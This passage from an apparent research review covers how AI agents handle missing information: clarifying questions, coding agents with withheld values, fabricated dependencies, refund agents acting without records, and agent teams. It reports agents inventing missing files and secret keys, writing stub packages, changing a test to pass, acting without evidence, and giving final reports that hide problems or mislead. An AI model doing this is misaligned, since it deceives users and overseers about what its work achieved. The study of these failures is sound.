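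Stating a stopping rule in the prompt had at most a partial effect. When the harness, the software that runs the agent, instead removed the search option after five useless results in a row, every model gave more correct answers with a failing source. The same rule might reduce the unfinished runs in HopRefusalBench, but the forced response could be either a refusal or a guess.

### Details that only the user knows

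When a request leaves out a detail that only the user knows, the agent has to ask for it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether retrieved passages make models less likely to ask. They gave ten older models 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions, with and without Wikipedia passages. The models did no searching themselves, so the passages added text but no extra steps.

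The passages reduced clarifying questions, but most models asked almost none to begin with. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions without the passages and 2.4% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. No GPT model exceeded 0.7% with or without the passages. Haiku became more selective, because its rate of unnecessary clarifying questions on the unambiguous items fell even more, from 5.4% to 0.5%.

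The same happened when Su and Cardie asked the models directly whether a question was ambiguous. Passages made GPT-4o less likely to call a question ambiguous, but no worse at telling ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. With passages, it called 62.4% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, down from 80.3%, and 35.8% of the unambiguous ones, down from 61.9%. Its d′ was about 0.6 without passages and 0.7 with them.

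Deep research agents, which search at length and write a report with citations, have the same weakness on larger tasks. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 176 cases in which junior researchers had to add information to a request to get a satisfactory report. The missing information was mostly the scope of the question, a technical term or a preference about the answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed these kinds of detail from the requests in three existing tests and gave the edited requests to three agents. The ranges below cover the three tests, with every applicable kind of detail removed.

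| Agent | Unaware of the gap | Stated an assumption | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 48–87% | 13–51% | 0–1% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 55–74% | 8–33% | 13–18% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 80–93% | 6–18% | 1–2% |

The reports became much less useful. On one test, Tongyi's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.33 out of 1. Some loss was inevitable because the researchers marked each report against the complete request. The citations still supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so a user could get a well-sourced report on the wrong question. For example, when the researchers replaced the name of one fungus with "a fungus", DR Tulu also wrote about other fungi, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

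Stating an assumption did not make the reports better. In three of four comparisons, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen, Dong and colleagues suggest that agents may mainly notice the more serious gaps, which are also the hardest to guess. A fair test would have an agent answer the same request with and without stating its assumption. Even if the report is no better, a stated assumption lets the user see what to correct.

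The agents also searched differently when details were missing. They moved between aspects of the topic more often and narrowed their queries less. Fewer of their search terms came from the user's request, and more came from neither the request nor anything they had retrieved. They also found more new documents, but did not make more use of them in later searches.

Some tests penalise an agent for asking questions. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for deep research agents, has no simulated user to answer them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes asked a question instead of starting work. This could end the run without a report, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Optimising an agent for this score would teach it to guess instead of asking.

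## Coding agents in repositories with a needed fact removed

A coding agent that guesses leaves a wrong value in a program that may run for months, rather than giving the user a wrong answer as a search agent does. Gaps in code are also hard to spot, and models scored poorly on AbsenceBench's pull requests even when they could see the complete version. Some of what an agent needs was never in the files, so the agent can't find it by searching. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers describe project conventions and past decisions that colleagues pass on by word of mouth.

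### Facts that neither the context nor memory supplies

An agent can get a fact from its context, because it read a file or somebody put the fact in the prompt, or from memory, because the model learned it in training. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, count the facts that an edit needs and that neither source supplies. They call this number the edit's coherence debt:

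D(e) = |C(e) \ (R ∪ K)|,

where C(e) is the set of facts that edit e needs, R is the set of facts in the context when the agent writes, and K is the set that the model remembers. R ∪ K contains every fact that is in at least one of the two sets. The backslash removes those facts from C(e), and the bars count what is left.

Suppose the new payment settings need five facts: the provider's web address, the name of the settings variable, the unit for amounts of money, the name of the web library's timeout argument, and the timeout value. The agent has read the first three in the repository. The model can supply the argument's name without reading it, and also the unit, because many providers count in cents. R ∪ K therefore covers every fact except the timeout value, so the debt is 1. Reading more of the repository can't reduce the debt, because no file contains that value.

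The researchers first checked that either source is enough. They invented four programming libraries and asked models to update code from each library's old version to its new one. Each task had 12 requirements, such as writing "mode = 'strict'" where the old version had "strict = True". Without the rules or the files, the models met none of the requirements in any of 154 trials. With both in the prompt, they met at least nine in 299 of 300 trials and all 12 in 213.

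Deleting a file doesn't guarantee that a fact is missing, because a model may remember what the file contained. The researchers asked for a similar update with Pydantic, a popular real library, again without showing any files. In 32 of 36 trials, the models passed the same 53 of 79 tests from memory. When the researchers renamed the library's parts, the models passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials.

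### Removing values one at a time

For the main experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues generated a task with eight groups of files. In each group, one file stores the group's own random whole number, and three other files depend on it. The agent must write the required value into the code and may not import it. Four tests check each group, for 32 in all.

The researchers then removed the number from k of the eight groups, either by deleting the file or by replacing its contents with a stub of the same length. They hid the tests from the agent because the tests contain the expected values, which the agent could have copied. They chose the k groups at random. If they had always removed the first k numbers, an agent working in order would have found the first two missing, concluded that the rest were missing too, and stopped.

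| Values removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed (median of six trials) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

The medians were the same for both ways of removing a value. Each missing number caused only the four tests that depended on it to fail.

Much of this follows from the design. An agent has almost no chance of guessing a random number, and the groups are independent, so a mistake in one can't break another. In a real repository, a single wrong value can affect many files or no tested files. The experiment does show that agents still completed the groups they had the facts for, and that extra effort didn't make up for a missing fact. In a second run, with four Claude models in Claude Code and with Codex, every configuration passed 50–53% of the tests when four values were missing and none when all eight were missing. With nothing missing, Haiku used 5.7 million input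 tokens to pass every test and Opus used 0.46 million.

### What agents did when every value was missing

When all eight values are removed, an agent scores zero whether it explains the problem or makes up eight numbers. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore also checked whether each agent said in its closing message that it was blocked or asked there for the missing value, and whether it created a missing file.

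| Model | Harness | Reported being blocked | Created the missing file | Carried on in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Claude Code | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fable | Claude Code | 6 of 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Sonnet | Claude Code | 2 of 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Haiku | Claude Code | 1 of 8 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | Codex | 0 of 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | opencode | 0 of 6 | 0 | 6 |

In one trial, the agent created all eight missing files, invented their contents and continued with the task. Other agents left placeholders in the code or wrote numbers with no source. Some looked for the value elsewhere in the repository, which is sensible before giving up.

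Opus passed every test when all the values were present and half of them when four were missing, so its reports don't come from a general reluctance to work. This suggests it can tell a complete task from an impossible one, at least when the gap is this obvious. An agent that tries to open a deleted file gets an error, so the agents that carried on probably noticed the gap but didn't act on it. But the researchers didn't examine the models' activations or reasoning for signs of detection.

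With only eight trials, a model that reports being blocked a quarter of the time would still produce no reports about one time in ten. The difference between Opus and GPT-5 is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between Opus and Fable, or between Sonnet and Haiku, could easily be. Only Haiku's rate is supported by more data, from a separate set of 96 trials in which it reported being blocked 13.5% of the time. A placeholder stating that the value had been withheld for a trial made no clear difference to how often Haiku reported being blocked (8 of 48 trials, against 5 of 48).

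Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that reporting the missing fact is a property of the model. This is reasonable for the four Claude models, which all ran in Claude Code. But GPT-5 ran only in Codex and GLM-5.2 only in opencode, so the harness may partly explain their failure to report. The opencode result is especially doubtful. The researchers dropped opencode from another experiment with hidden tests because it looked for its task file in the wrong folder, and the same fault may have affected these six trials.

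### Gaps that produce no error

The payment job has a less obvious gap, because every file is where it should be and nothing fails when the agent writes 30. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on gaps of this kind. It adds three to five "blockers" to each of 150 software tasks and 150 database queries that strong models could already solve. About 42% of the blockers are missing details, such as the value a parser should return when it fails. The rest are ambiguities and contradictions. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who reveals a detail only if asked about it.

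Four models solved 67–85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the details from the start. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 1–9%. They resolved 24–36% of the blockers, though the prompt told them to ask about anything they couldn't find out themselves.

Agents usually have to start the work before they can notice such gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An agent asked to list its questions before it begins would therefore miss most of the blockers.

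Models have improved much since then. On the current leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, GPT-5.3 Codex scores 4.33, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.33 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 79.67. The score covers both kinds of task and appears to be the percentage solved in at least one of three attempts. It doesn't penalise unnecessary questions, so some of the improvement could come from models asking more questions whether or not they need the answers.

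Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) found in *HiL-Dynamics* that the harness also affects performance. With default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Tuned instructions and an extra tool for asking questions raised these figures to 53% and 15%. Codex responded strongly to an instruction that it must ask or fail the task, while Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring the answer from the existing code.

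These results are nearly the opposite of those from the deleted-file tests, where Opus always reported the problem and Codex never did. The two experiments used different GPT models and different tasks. An agent that reliably reports a missing file may still fill in an unspecified value without comment, so a company can't infer how an agent handles unspecified values from how it handles missing files.

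### Packages replaced by stand-ins

Code also depends on packages, software that other people maintain. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studied agents that install whatever a repository needs to run its tests. Matter built four repositories that each need a package the agent can't obtain. One package, for example, is on a private server that requires a password. A file in each repository explains where the package normally comes from.

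The agents first tried to install the package. When that failed, they almost always wrote a stub, a stand-in with the same name that lets the tests run but doesn't do what the package does. This happened in two harnesses, Repo2Run and SetupX, and with models from four developers. Most agents never opened the file with instructions on where to get the package, and both harnesses reported success.

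Matter also altered four real projects and gave them to SetupX. In three (lark, kedro and supervision), Matter removed a component that the tests needed but was available from public sources. SetupX found and restored the right component each time. In the fourth, nonebot2, Matter added a security check that depends on a secret key stored nowhere in the repository. SetupX searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a package that returned the invented key and changed the test to expect the matching signature.

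When something is missing from the repository, an agent has to work out whether a legitimate source for it exists before stopping. Stopping immediately would have been wrong for three of these four projects. A public search can settle whether a source exists for an open-source component, but not for a secret key or a private contract.

The logs show that some agents identified the correct action. One agent quoted a rule against writing replacements and concluded that it should report a failure, but then described the replacement as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires" and wrote it. With SetupX and Qwen3.5 Plus, adding the rule to the prompt reduced fabrication from 16 of 16 runs to 15 of 24.

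To find out what would stop the behaviour, Matter built a simpler agent and tested it on two impossible repositories. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent passed the tests, which it could do only by cheating.

| Change to the agent | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool and general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
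| Same, with a rule against replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
| Rule against replacements in the system prompt | 3 | 0 |
| System prompt rule and reporting tool; reporting ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when given it without a policy. The rule in the system prompt stopped most of Qwen's fabrication, but the other 13 runs continued to the step limit. Qwen needed both a rule that named the behaviour and a way to finish.

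None of these changes caused false alarms on a third repository, which could be set up with a documented script. The agents succeeded in all eight runs of every condition and never reported a problem. But this control was easy, and the experiment covers only two models and two kinds of missing package. The best combination also didn't transfer directly to Repo2Run, where cheating stopped only after Matter replaced a prompt that kept reminding the agent to pass the tests.

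A larger experiment found the same weakness with missing packages. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop: The Evidence-Action Gap in Coding Agents*, gave eight models repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as a source file they had no permission to read. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent's own commands produced enough evidence that it needed help, typically within eight steps. Still, 33.5% of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. Giving agents a tool for handing the task to a person reduced that share to 6.6%.

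The tool did not help when the obstacle was a missing package. The researchers counted a run's ending as acceptable if the agent asked for help or marked its work as unverified. For unreadable source files, the tool raised the share of acceptable endings from 54.7% to 98.7%. For missing packages, the share fell from 43.9% to 39.8%, a drop small enough to be chance. One possible reason is that an agent can write a stand-in for a package and then no longer treat the missing package as an obstacle.

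The tool caused few false alarms. Agents gave up too early in ten of the 816 runs where the fault cleared after two failed commands, and nine of those ten runs used GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Irrelevant material when nothing is missing

None of these experiments varied the amount of irrelevant material. Mohammadi and colleagues varied it in separate tests, but always with the needed facts available.

One test put the required value in the prompt, followed by irrelevant filler and then the instruction to use it. Sonnet used the value correctly in every trial, with up to 128,000 characters of filler, and failed every trial in which the value was missing. Two smaller models without tools did equally well with up to 200,000 characters. This was an easy retrieval test, because 200,000 characters is only about 50,000 tokens and nothing in the filler resembled the value. Perfect scores also can't show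 whether the filler had a small effect.

In another experiment, agents had to update two Pydantic applications, and a run succeeded only if it passed the full test suite. The researchers added irrelevant material either as separate documents, which the agent could skip, or as extra code inside the files it had to edit.

| Repository | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
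| Separate irrelevant documents | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Irrelevant code inside required files | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Same, without subagents | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The separate documents did no visible harm, but padding inside the required files coincided with more failures, probably because an agent can't skip a file it has to edit. The samples are tiny, though, and one more success in three runs changes the rate by 33 points. Claude's five failed runs also failed only narrowly, since they still passed 97–99% of the tests.

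In the six runs with padded files, the agents could divide the work among subagents, each with its own context. When a single Codex agent did the whole job in the same padded repository (last row), it succeeded all three times, so dividing the work may have hurt Codex more than the padding did.

A much larger comparison suggests that a confusing repository lowers performance. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the repositories of an established set of bug-fixing tasks without changing what the programs do. They placed lookalikes beside the file with the bug, routed imports through four intermediate files and moved constants into separate files. On average, eight models fixed 66.8% of the bugs in the original repositories and 49.8% in the altered ones, and the number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Each alteration lowered performance by itself, but only the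 lookalikes are hard negatives. The other two keep the needed facts in the repository but make the agent go through more files to reach them.

Neither study combined irrelevant material with a missing fact, so there are no results for the cell of the four-cell design that best matches the payment job. The task with eight groups would be well suited to testing this combination. Researchers could remove a value, add files with similar values for other purposes, and count how often agents copy one of them. They would also need a complete version of the same files to count false alarms, and far more than three runs per condition.

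### Why passing tests can hide a gap

A test compares a program's behaviour with an expectation somebody wrote down. In the payment job, the test passes because the code and the test are wrong in the same way. A test based on the contract would catch the mistake, but the person writing that test would need the number and could have added it to the repository.

Stand-in packages pass because the agent writes them to satisfy the tests. A stub may return the value a test expects without doing any of the work customers rely on. Some harnesses check even less. In Repo2Run, a repository counts as ready once the testing program can load the tests, without running them, so a stub with the right names is enough.

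An agent may also guess the missing value correctly, for instance because it is a common default, and score the same as an agent that asked the right person. Trinh and colleagues limited this problem by discarding any task that models could solve more than 5% of the time without asking. Ordinary coding benchmarks don't filter tasks this way, so a high score on them may include guesses that would fail in another company's repository.

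### Why a log of files read cannot reveal one

A company might instead check whether the agent read everything relevant before it edited a file. Mohammadi and colleagues tried this by looking at the files linked to the edited file by imports and scoring each edit on the share of them the agent had read shortly before. They found that this score can't measure missing facts.

A log of what the agent read doesn't show what the model remembers. In the earlier example, the agent read three of the five facts and remembered a fourth. Counting from the log would give two missing facts, when only the timeout was missing. The count is always too high by the number of needed facts that the model remembers but hasn't read. In a simulation of 1,089 edits, 124 had no missing facts, but a check based on reading reported missing facts in 119 of those.

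The opposite error, crediting an agent with a fact it doesn't have, is more dangerous. A log records which files an agent opened but not what it learned, so an agent that opened every relevant file in the payment repository may still not have the timeout. As the researchers removed more values, agents' attempts to read the missing files rose from 5.5 to 10 to 13. When agents created the missing files themselves and read them back, the score reached a perfect 1.0 even though no required fact was available. Excluding files that the agent had written lowered the score to 0.

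A log also cannot show that a file is out of date. In another experiment, the researchers gave agents a written coding standard that contradicted the better practice in the existing code. The agents followed the standard in every decision, so they never chose the better form, whereas agents with no standard chose it 33% of the time. An outdated document can therefore do more harm than a missing one, much like the falsified passages in Setiawan's experiment.

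On real bug-fixing tasks, the score predicted success no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). The researchers suggest that the models already knew these popular repositories, or that imports are a poor guide to what an edit needs. In their own generated tasks, import links captured only 40% of the true dependencies.

They recommend checking what the agent writes instead. Before each edit, the agent would record the facts it relies on and the file version each came from. For the payment timeout, an honest record would give a placeholder in a test file as the source, and a reviewer could reject that for a live setting. Someone would still have to check the record against the files, because it is the agent's own account. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* that coding agents' final reports often leave out problems the agents encountered.

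## Tool-using agents when a decisive record is withheld

A model can't learn from training whether a shop charged a particular customer twice, because only the shop's records contain that fact. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built SafeActBench from tasks that depend on such facts. The benchmark tests agents that issue refunds, send documents and update records.

In the researchers' main example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge and then notify the customer. Before refunding charge C2, it must establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. Suppose the agent looks up a different charge, C1, sees $49.99 and refunds $49.99 for C2. If C2 happens to be a duplicate charge of $49.99, the customer gets the correct refund. SafeActBench still counts the run as a failure, because the agent never looked at C2. The rule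 is

Supported(a) ⇔ the agent established every r in R(a) before a,

where a is an action and R(a) is the set of facts it requires. A fact counts only if it comes from the task description or an earlier tool response and concerns the right item in its current state. The same rule covers later steps. If the refund returns the reference number R42 and the notification has to include it, the agent must wait for that number and use it.

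A program checks each run by tracing every fact to its source. Human reviewers judged whether one action in each of 300 runs had support, and they disagreed with the program in only five cases.

### Judging an action and carrying one out

SafeActBench has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. They are divided into five protocols.

| Protocol | Cases | What the agent has to do | Success rates |
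|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 86 | Decide whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action | 77.9–97.7% |
| V0 | 175 | Investigate, then take no action | 34.3–72.6% |
| V1 | 131 | Investigate, then take one action | 31.3–61.1% |
| V2 | 132 | Take several actions in a fixed order | 12.1–65.2% |
| V3 | 132 | Take several actions, some of which depend on others | 34.1–65.9% |

The success rates cover ten model–harness pairs. Five models (GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) each ran in a harness associated with their own family, such as Claude Code, and in a shared one called Inspect. Every pair did better at judging a proposed action than on any of the four interactive protocols.

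To check whether the interactive cases were simply harder, Lin and colleagues gave three of the pairs the same 100 V1 cases in two forms. When the agents received all the evidence and a proposed action, they judged 95–99% of the actions correctly. When they had to find the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they succeeded in 28–52% of cases. All 100 proposed actions were valid, so an agent that approved everything would have scored 100%, but the agents also rejected all 24 invalid actions in a separate check.

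In a second comparison, the agents received a proposed action in both forms and only had to choose whether to allow, block or defer it. The gap for the same three pairs was between −10 and 13 points, down from 43–69. An agent could make the right choice here without establishing every required fact, so SafeActBench's strict scoring probably explains part of the larger gap. Having to construct the action may explain some of the rest.

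Most V1 failures began before the agent acted. In 37–67% of the V1 runs in which an agent acted, it had not yet completed the required investigation. When agents completed the investigation first, nine of the ten pairs succeeded in at least 93% of runs.

Most V0 failures were runs in which the agent rightly took no action but stopped investigating too early, so a low V0 score doesn't mean that an agent often did harm. A run can also fail after a thorough investigation. In one case, Claude Code searched for proof that a customer had cancelled a subscription, found no record and issued no refund. The run failed because the agent reported "block" instead of "defer", the correct label for missing evidence.

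### Withholding the record

To test how agents respond to a missing fact, Lin and colleagues took 43 of the V1 cases and made one decisive record unavailable in each. They kept the task and tools the same and tested three models in their own harnesses: DeepSeek in DeepSeek Harness, GLM in ZCode and Qwen in Qwen Code.

Withholding the record made agents 37.2–45.2 percentage points less likely to act, depending on the model. They still acted in 46.5–53.5% of the episodes where it was withheld. In the refund example, an agent would issue the refund about half the time without the record that shows the charge is a duplicate.

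The agents acted in 66 episodes with the record withheld, and in 65 of these they had called the tool that should have returned it. They also called that tool more often than when the record was available. DeepSeek's average rose from 1.12 to 2.57 calls, GLM's from 1.14 to 1.74 and Qwen's from 1.30 to 2.26. The extra calls suggest, but don't prove, that many agents responded to the gap by looking again, then acted anyway. An agent may have used the tool to request another record, or may not have noticed that this one was missing before it acted.

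The paired results allow a rough estimate of how well the agents distinguished cases with the record from cases without it. With the record available, DeepSeek acted in 41 of 42 matched cases, GLM in 36 of 43 and Qwen in 42 of 43. If every failure to act counts as reporting a gap, d′ (a measure of this ability) is about 1.9 for DeepSeek and Qwen and 1.1 for GLM. DeepSeek and Qwen therefore distinguished the cases fairly well, but needed a lot of evidence of a problem before stopping. The assumption inflates these estimates, because an agent can fail to act without recognising the gap. Four of GLM's pairs, for example, included an invalid output.

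Checking outcomes alone would miss this failure. The researchers made these cases by hiding a record that would have supported the action, so an agent that acted without it could still issue the right refund. Acting without such a record would also lead the agent to refund charges that were not duplicates.

The experiment didn't include Claude or GPT, but the second comparison of judging and acting gives some indication of how they might do. A third of its 99 scenarios had a decisive record withheld. Claude Code made five errors across all 99, so it correctly deferred in at least 28 of those 33 scenarios, and GPT in Codex did so in at least 27. However, the agents could choose "defer" from a list of three options, which makes stopping easier than when a user has just asked for a refund.

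### Adding irrelevant records

Few studies combine a missing fact with added irrelevant material, but Lin and colleagues did so on the same cases. They first gave the agents the relevant tool responses directly, as an "evidence package". They then added irrelevant records and compared the results, both with and without the decisive record. Changes in action are in percentage points.

| Effect of adding irrelevant records | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
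|---|---|---|---|
| Record available: extra information calls | +1.65 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Record available: change in action | −2.3 | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| Record withheld: extra information calls | +1.02 | +1.19 | +1.02 |
| Record withheld: change in action | +4.7 | +4.8 | +9.3 |

When the decisive record was withheld, irrelevant records led agents to make 1.0–1.2 more information calls per episode. For all three models, this increase was too large to be chance. There was no detectable change in how often the agents acted, since the confidence interval for that change included zero in all three.

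These are the four cells of the design described in the first section. Agents should act when the record is available and stop when it is withheld. By that standard, irrelevant records lowered DeepSeek's performance by 2.3 points when the record was available and by 4.7 points when it was withheld. The difference between these two effects is 2.4 points for DeepSeek, 2.4 for GLM and 9.3 for Qwen. All three differences are in the direction that would be expected if irrelevant records especially harmed the ability to notice a missing record. But one case is worth 2.3 points, so the differences amount to between one and four cases per model.

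An experiment with 43 cases could easily have missed a substantial effect. Qwen's estimate was 9.3 points with an interval that included zero, so if the interval is roughly symmetrical, it also includes effects of about 19 points. In another comparison on the same cases, showing agents the evidence package lowered action by 11.6 points for DeepSeek, 14.0 for GLM and 23.3 for Qwen, but only Qwen's drop was distinguishable from zero.

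If irrelevant records changed an agent's decision in a fifth of the cases, the margin of error with 43 cases would be about 13 percentage points either way, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 300 cases. The experiment therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for DeepSeek and GLM, but it does not rule out one of 10 points, which would matter to a company that handles thousands of refunds.

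The kind of distractor could also matter. The experiment compared having irrelevant records with having none, but didn't vary how closely those records resembled the missing one. In the legal study by Franzone and colleagues, passages similar to the question did far more harm than random ones. In this experiment, similar distractors would be records of other charges to the same customer, for the same amount and in the same week.

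### Why a reassuring claim made agents stop

Lin and colleagues also tried four changes to how they presented the task, all with the decisive record withheld. The first removed the distractors from the evidence package. In the second, the person requesting the action said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The third made the task urgent, and the fourth added a system warning that missing evidence does not imply safety. The table gives the number of cases, out of 43, in which each agent acted.

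| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record withheld, no other change | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Evidence package | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Requester's claim | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Urgency | 18 | 18 | 23 (of 42) |
| Warning | 21 | 20 | 21 |

Only the requester's claim clearly made all three models act less often, which is surprising because the claim was meant to reassure. Urgency and the warning made no detectable difference, though with 43 cases a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

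The claim may have worked by naming the missing record, which gave an agent that would otherwise have overlooked it something specific to look for. The agent could then see that the tools returned nothing to support the claim. Listing the facts similarly helped the models that checked clinical notes. The warning was about missing evidence in general, so it gave the agent nothing to look up.

The conflict between the claim and the tool responses may also have helped, because the agent had two contradictory things in its context rather than just a missing record. But agents are not generally good at acting on contradictions. In AgentAbstain, the paired test by Liu and colleagues, conflicting evidence was the hardest of eight categories, and agents got both tasks right in only 28% of its pairs.

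Another possibility is that the agents became suspicious. A requester who insists that a check has already been done can seem to be trying to avoid it, and the models may have been trained to resist such pressure. In that case, the claim might also make them refuse legitimate requests. The study reports the claim's effect only when the record was missing, so we don't know how often this happens.

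Two more conditions would help separate these explanations. The first would add a neutral sentence, such as "This refund requires a record showing that the charge is a duplicate." If this stopped agents as often as the claim did, naming the record would be enough to stop them, and companies could put such sentences in their agents' instructions. The second would make the same claim when the record was available. If agents then found the record and acted, the claim would have improved their checking without making them refuse more in general.

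Lin and colleagues also tested a more systematic way for agents to find the information they need. Before acting, the agent lists the open questions that could change its decision and looks up the answers in batches of up to three. It then fills in a form, marking each condition as supported, missing or violated. A program checks that the form is complete, but the model decides whether the evidence is good enough.

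On tasks with a single action, this raised GPT's success rate in Codex from 52.7% to 74.0% and Qwen's in Qwen Code from 58.8% to 78.6%, but lowered GLM's in ZCode from 32.1% to 27.5%. Results were worse over all four interactive protocols, where Qwen improved from 62.1% to 73.7% but Claude fell from 62.6% to 53.5%, mainly because it failed more of the tasks with several actions. A form can make an agent consider what is missing, but the agent must still notice the gap to fill it in correctly.

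### Which gaps agents notice

AgentAbstain provides stronger evidence that agents see a problem and continue than SafeActBench, which can show only that agents called the right tool. In some AgentAbstain tasks, a problem such as a failed tool or a conflict between two records becomes visible only through a tool response. In 74% of the failures to abstain on those tasks, the agent had already received the response that should have stopped it.

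Liu and colleagues tested 17 models in four harnesses on pairs of tasks, each with one task the agent should carry out and an altered version it should decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, agents completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but abstained on only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Agents that could do a task were no more likely than those that couldn't to recognise when its altered version called for stopping.

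Agents got both tasks right in 61% of pairs on average when the problem was an inadequate or failed tool, but in 40% when it was missing, ambiguous or conflicting information. Similarly, coding agents often handled a deleted file differently from an unspecified value. An unspecified detail may produce no signal, whereas a failed tool returns an error.

Agents were also no more careful when a mistake would have consequences. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and on 61.8% of those that were only requests for information. In one task, seven models noticed that the instructions for rebooking a customer's flight contradicted each other only after cancelling the flight.

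In HiL-Bench, from Scale Labs, agents can ask for missing details, so an agent that notices a gap can still finish the task. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" but isn't told how short a stop must be to count as quick. In at least one of three attempts, four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks when given all the details, but 5–39% when they had to work out what to ask.

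GPT-5.3 Codex resolved only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks because it rarely asked about them. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved far more, but it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The researchers attributed some failures to confusing databases, in which agents chose the wrong table, column or definition. Distractors may have caused these errors, but HiL-Bench doesn't vary how confusing the databases are.

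Scale Labs also trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. Without the penalty, the rewards would encourage the model to ask about everything. After training on 120 tasks, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, so the models had learned more than the gaps typical of one kind of work.

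According to Liu and colleagues, *Agentic Abstention*, by Luo, Wen and Wang (2026), adapts existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some tasks become impossible, for instance because the item the user wants is missing from the shop. It measures both whether agents stop and how quickly. An agent that stops after its first failed search uses much less compute than one that stops after fifty.

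These tests also need a baseline for mistakes not caused by missing information. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), a newer test that hides critical facts from agents, reports that GPT-6-Luna took an unsafe action in 3.0% of tasks even when it had all the evidence.

### Missing documents that a colleague holds

A document can be missing from an agent's own files but available from another agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate files had to work together. In the legal tasks, a lead agent writes a document such as a memo or contract review, with help from specialist agents that hold some of the source material. The lead can list and message the other agents but can't open their files.

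Many leads noticed that documents were missing but wrote the memo without asking for them. In one task about a fee letter, a lead running in Codex listed the missing documents and decided to work from the two it had. It stated this limitation clearly in its memo and warned that the missing commitment letter might already contain one of the terms under discussion. One of its three colleagues had that letter, but the lead contacted none of them.

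These leads noticed the missing information and reported it honestly, so they would pass many of the tests described so far. But their reports were misleading about whether anyone could supply it. In an antitrust case, another lead wrote that it hadn't reviewed an expert report and a set of sales data because they were "not provided", even though two of its colleagues had them. A reader would conclude that the team didn't have the documents.

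Other leads did ask. One working on an antitrust briefing saw that its assignment mentioned eight source documents but its folder contained four. It listed the four and asked a colleague whether the others were available.

Whether a lead contacted its colleagues depended mostly on how the task described the missing documents. Leads usually asked when the task named the colleague who held a document, and often didn't when they had to find the right colleague in the list of agents. In 46 runs, a Codex lead sent no messages and never mentioned the agents on the list. A company could therefore get better results by stating in each task who holds which documents, though this works only if somebody already knows what will be missing.

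The quality scores mostly did not reflect the missing documents. The lead that asked about its four missing documents scored 0.77 out of 1, and the one that worked without the commitment letter scored 0.74. A third lead scored 0.91 on a zoning report without the text of the zoning rules, which the only other agent on its team had. The tasks differed, so these scores can't measure the value of asking, but they show that a lead can score well without obtaining an important document.

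Asking a colleague also adds the risk of a wrong answer. Shekkizhar et al. found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check a colleague's factual claim. This seems to conflict with SafeActBench, where a requester's claim made agents more cautious. One difference is that the SafeActBench agents could query the relevant tool themselves, while an agent in a team often has no access to its colleague's sources.

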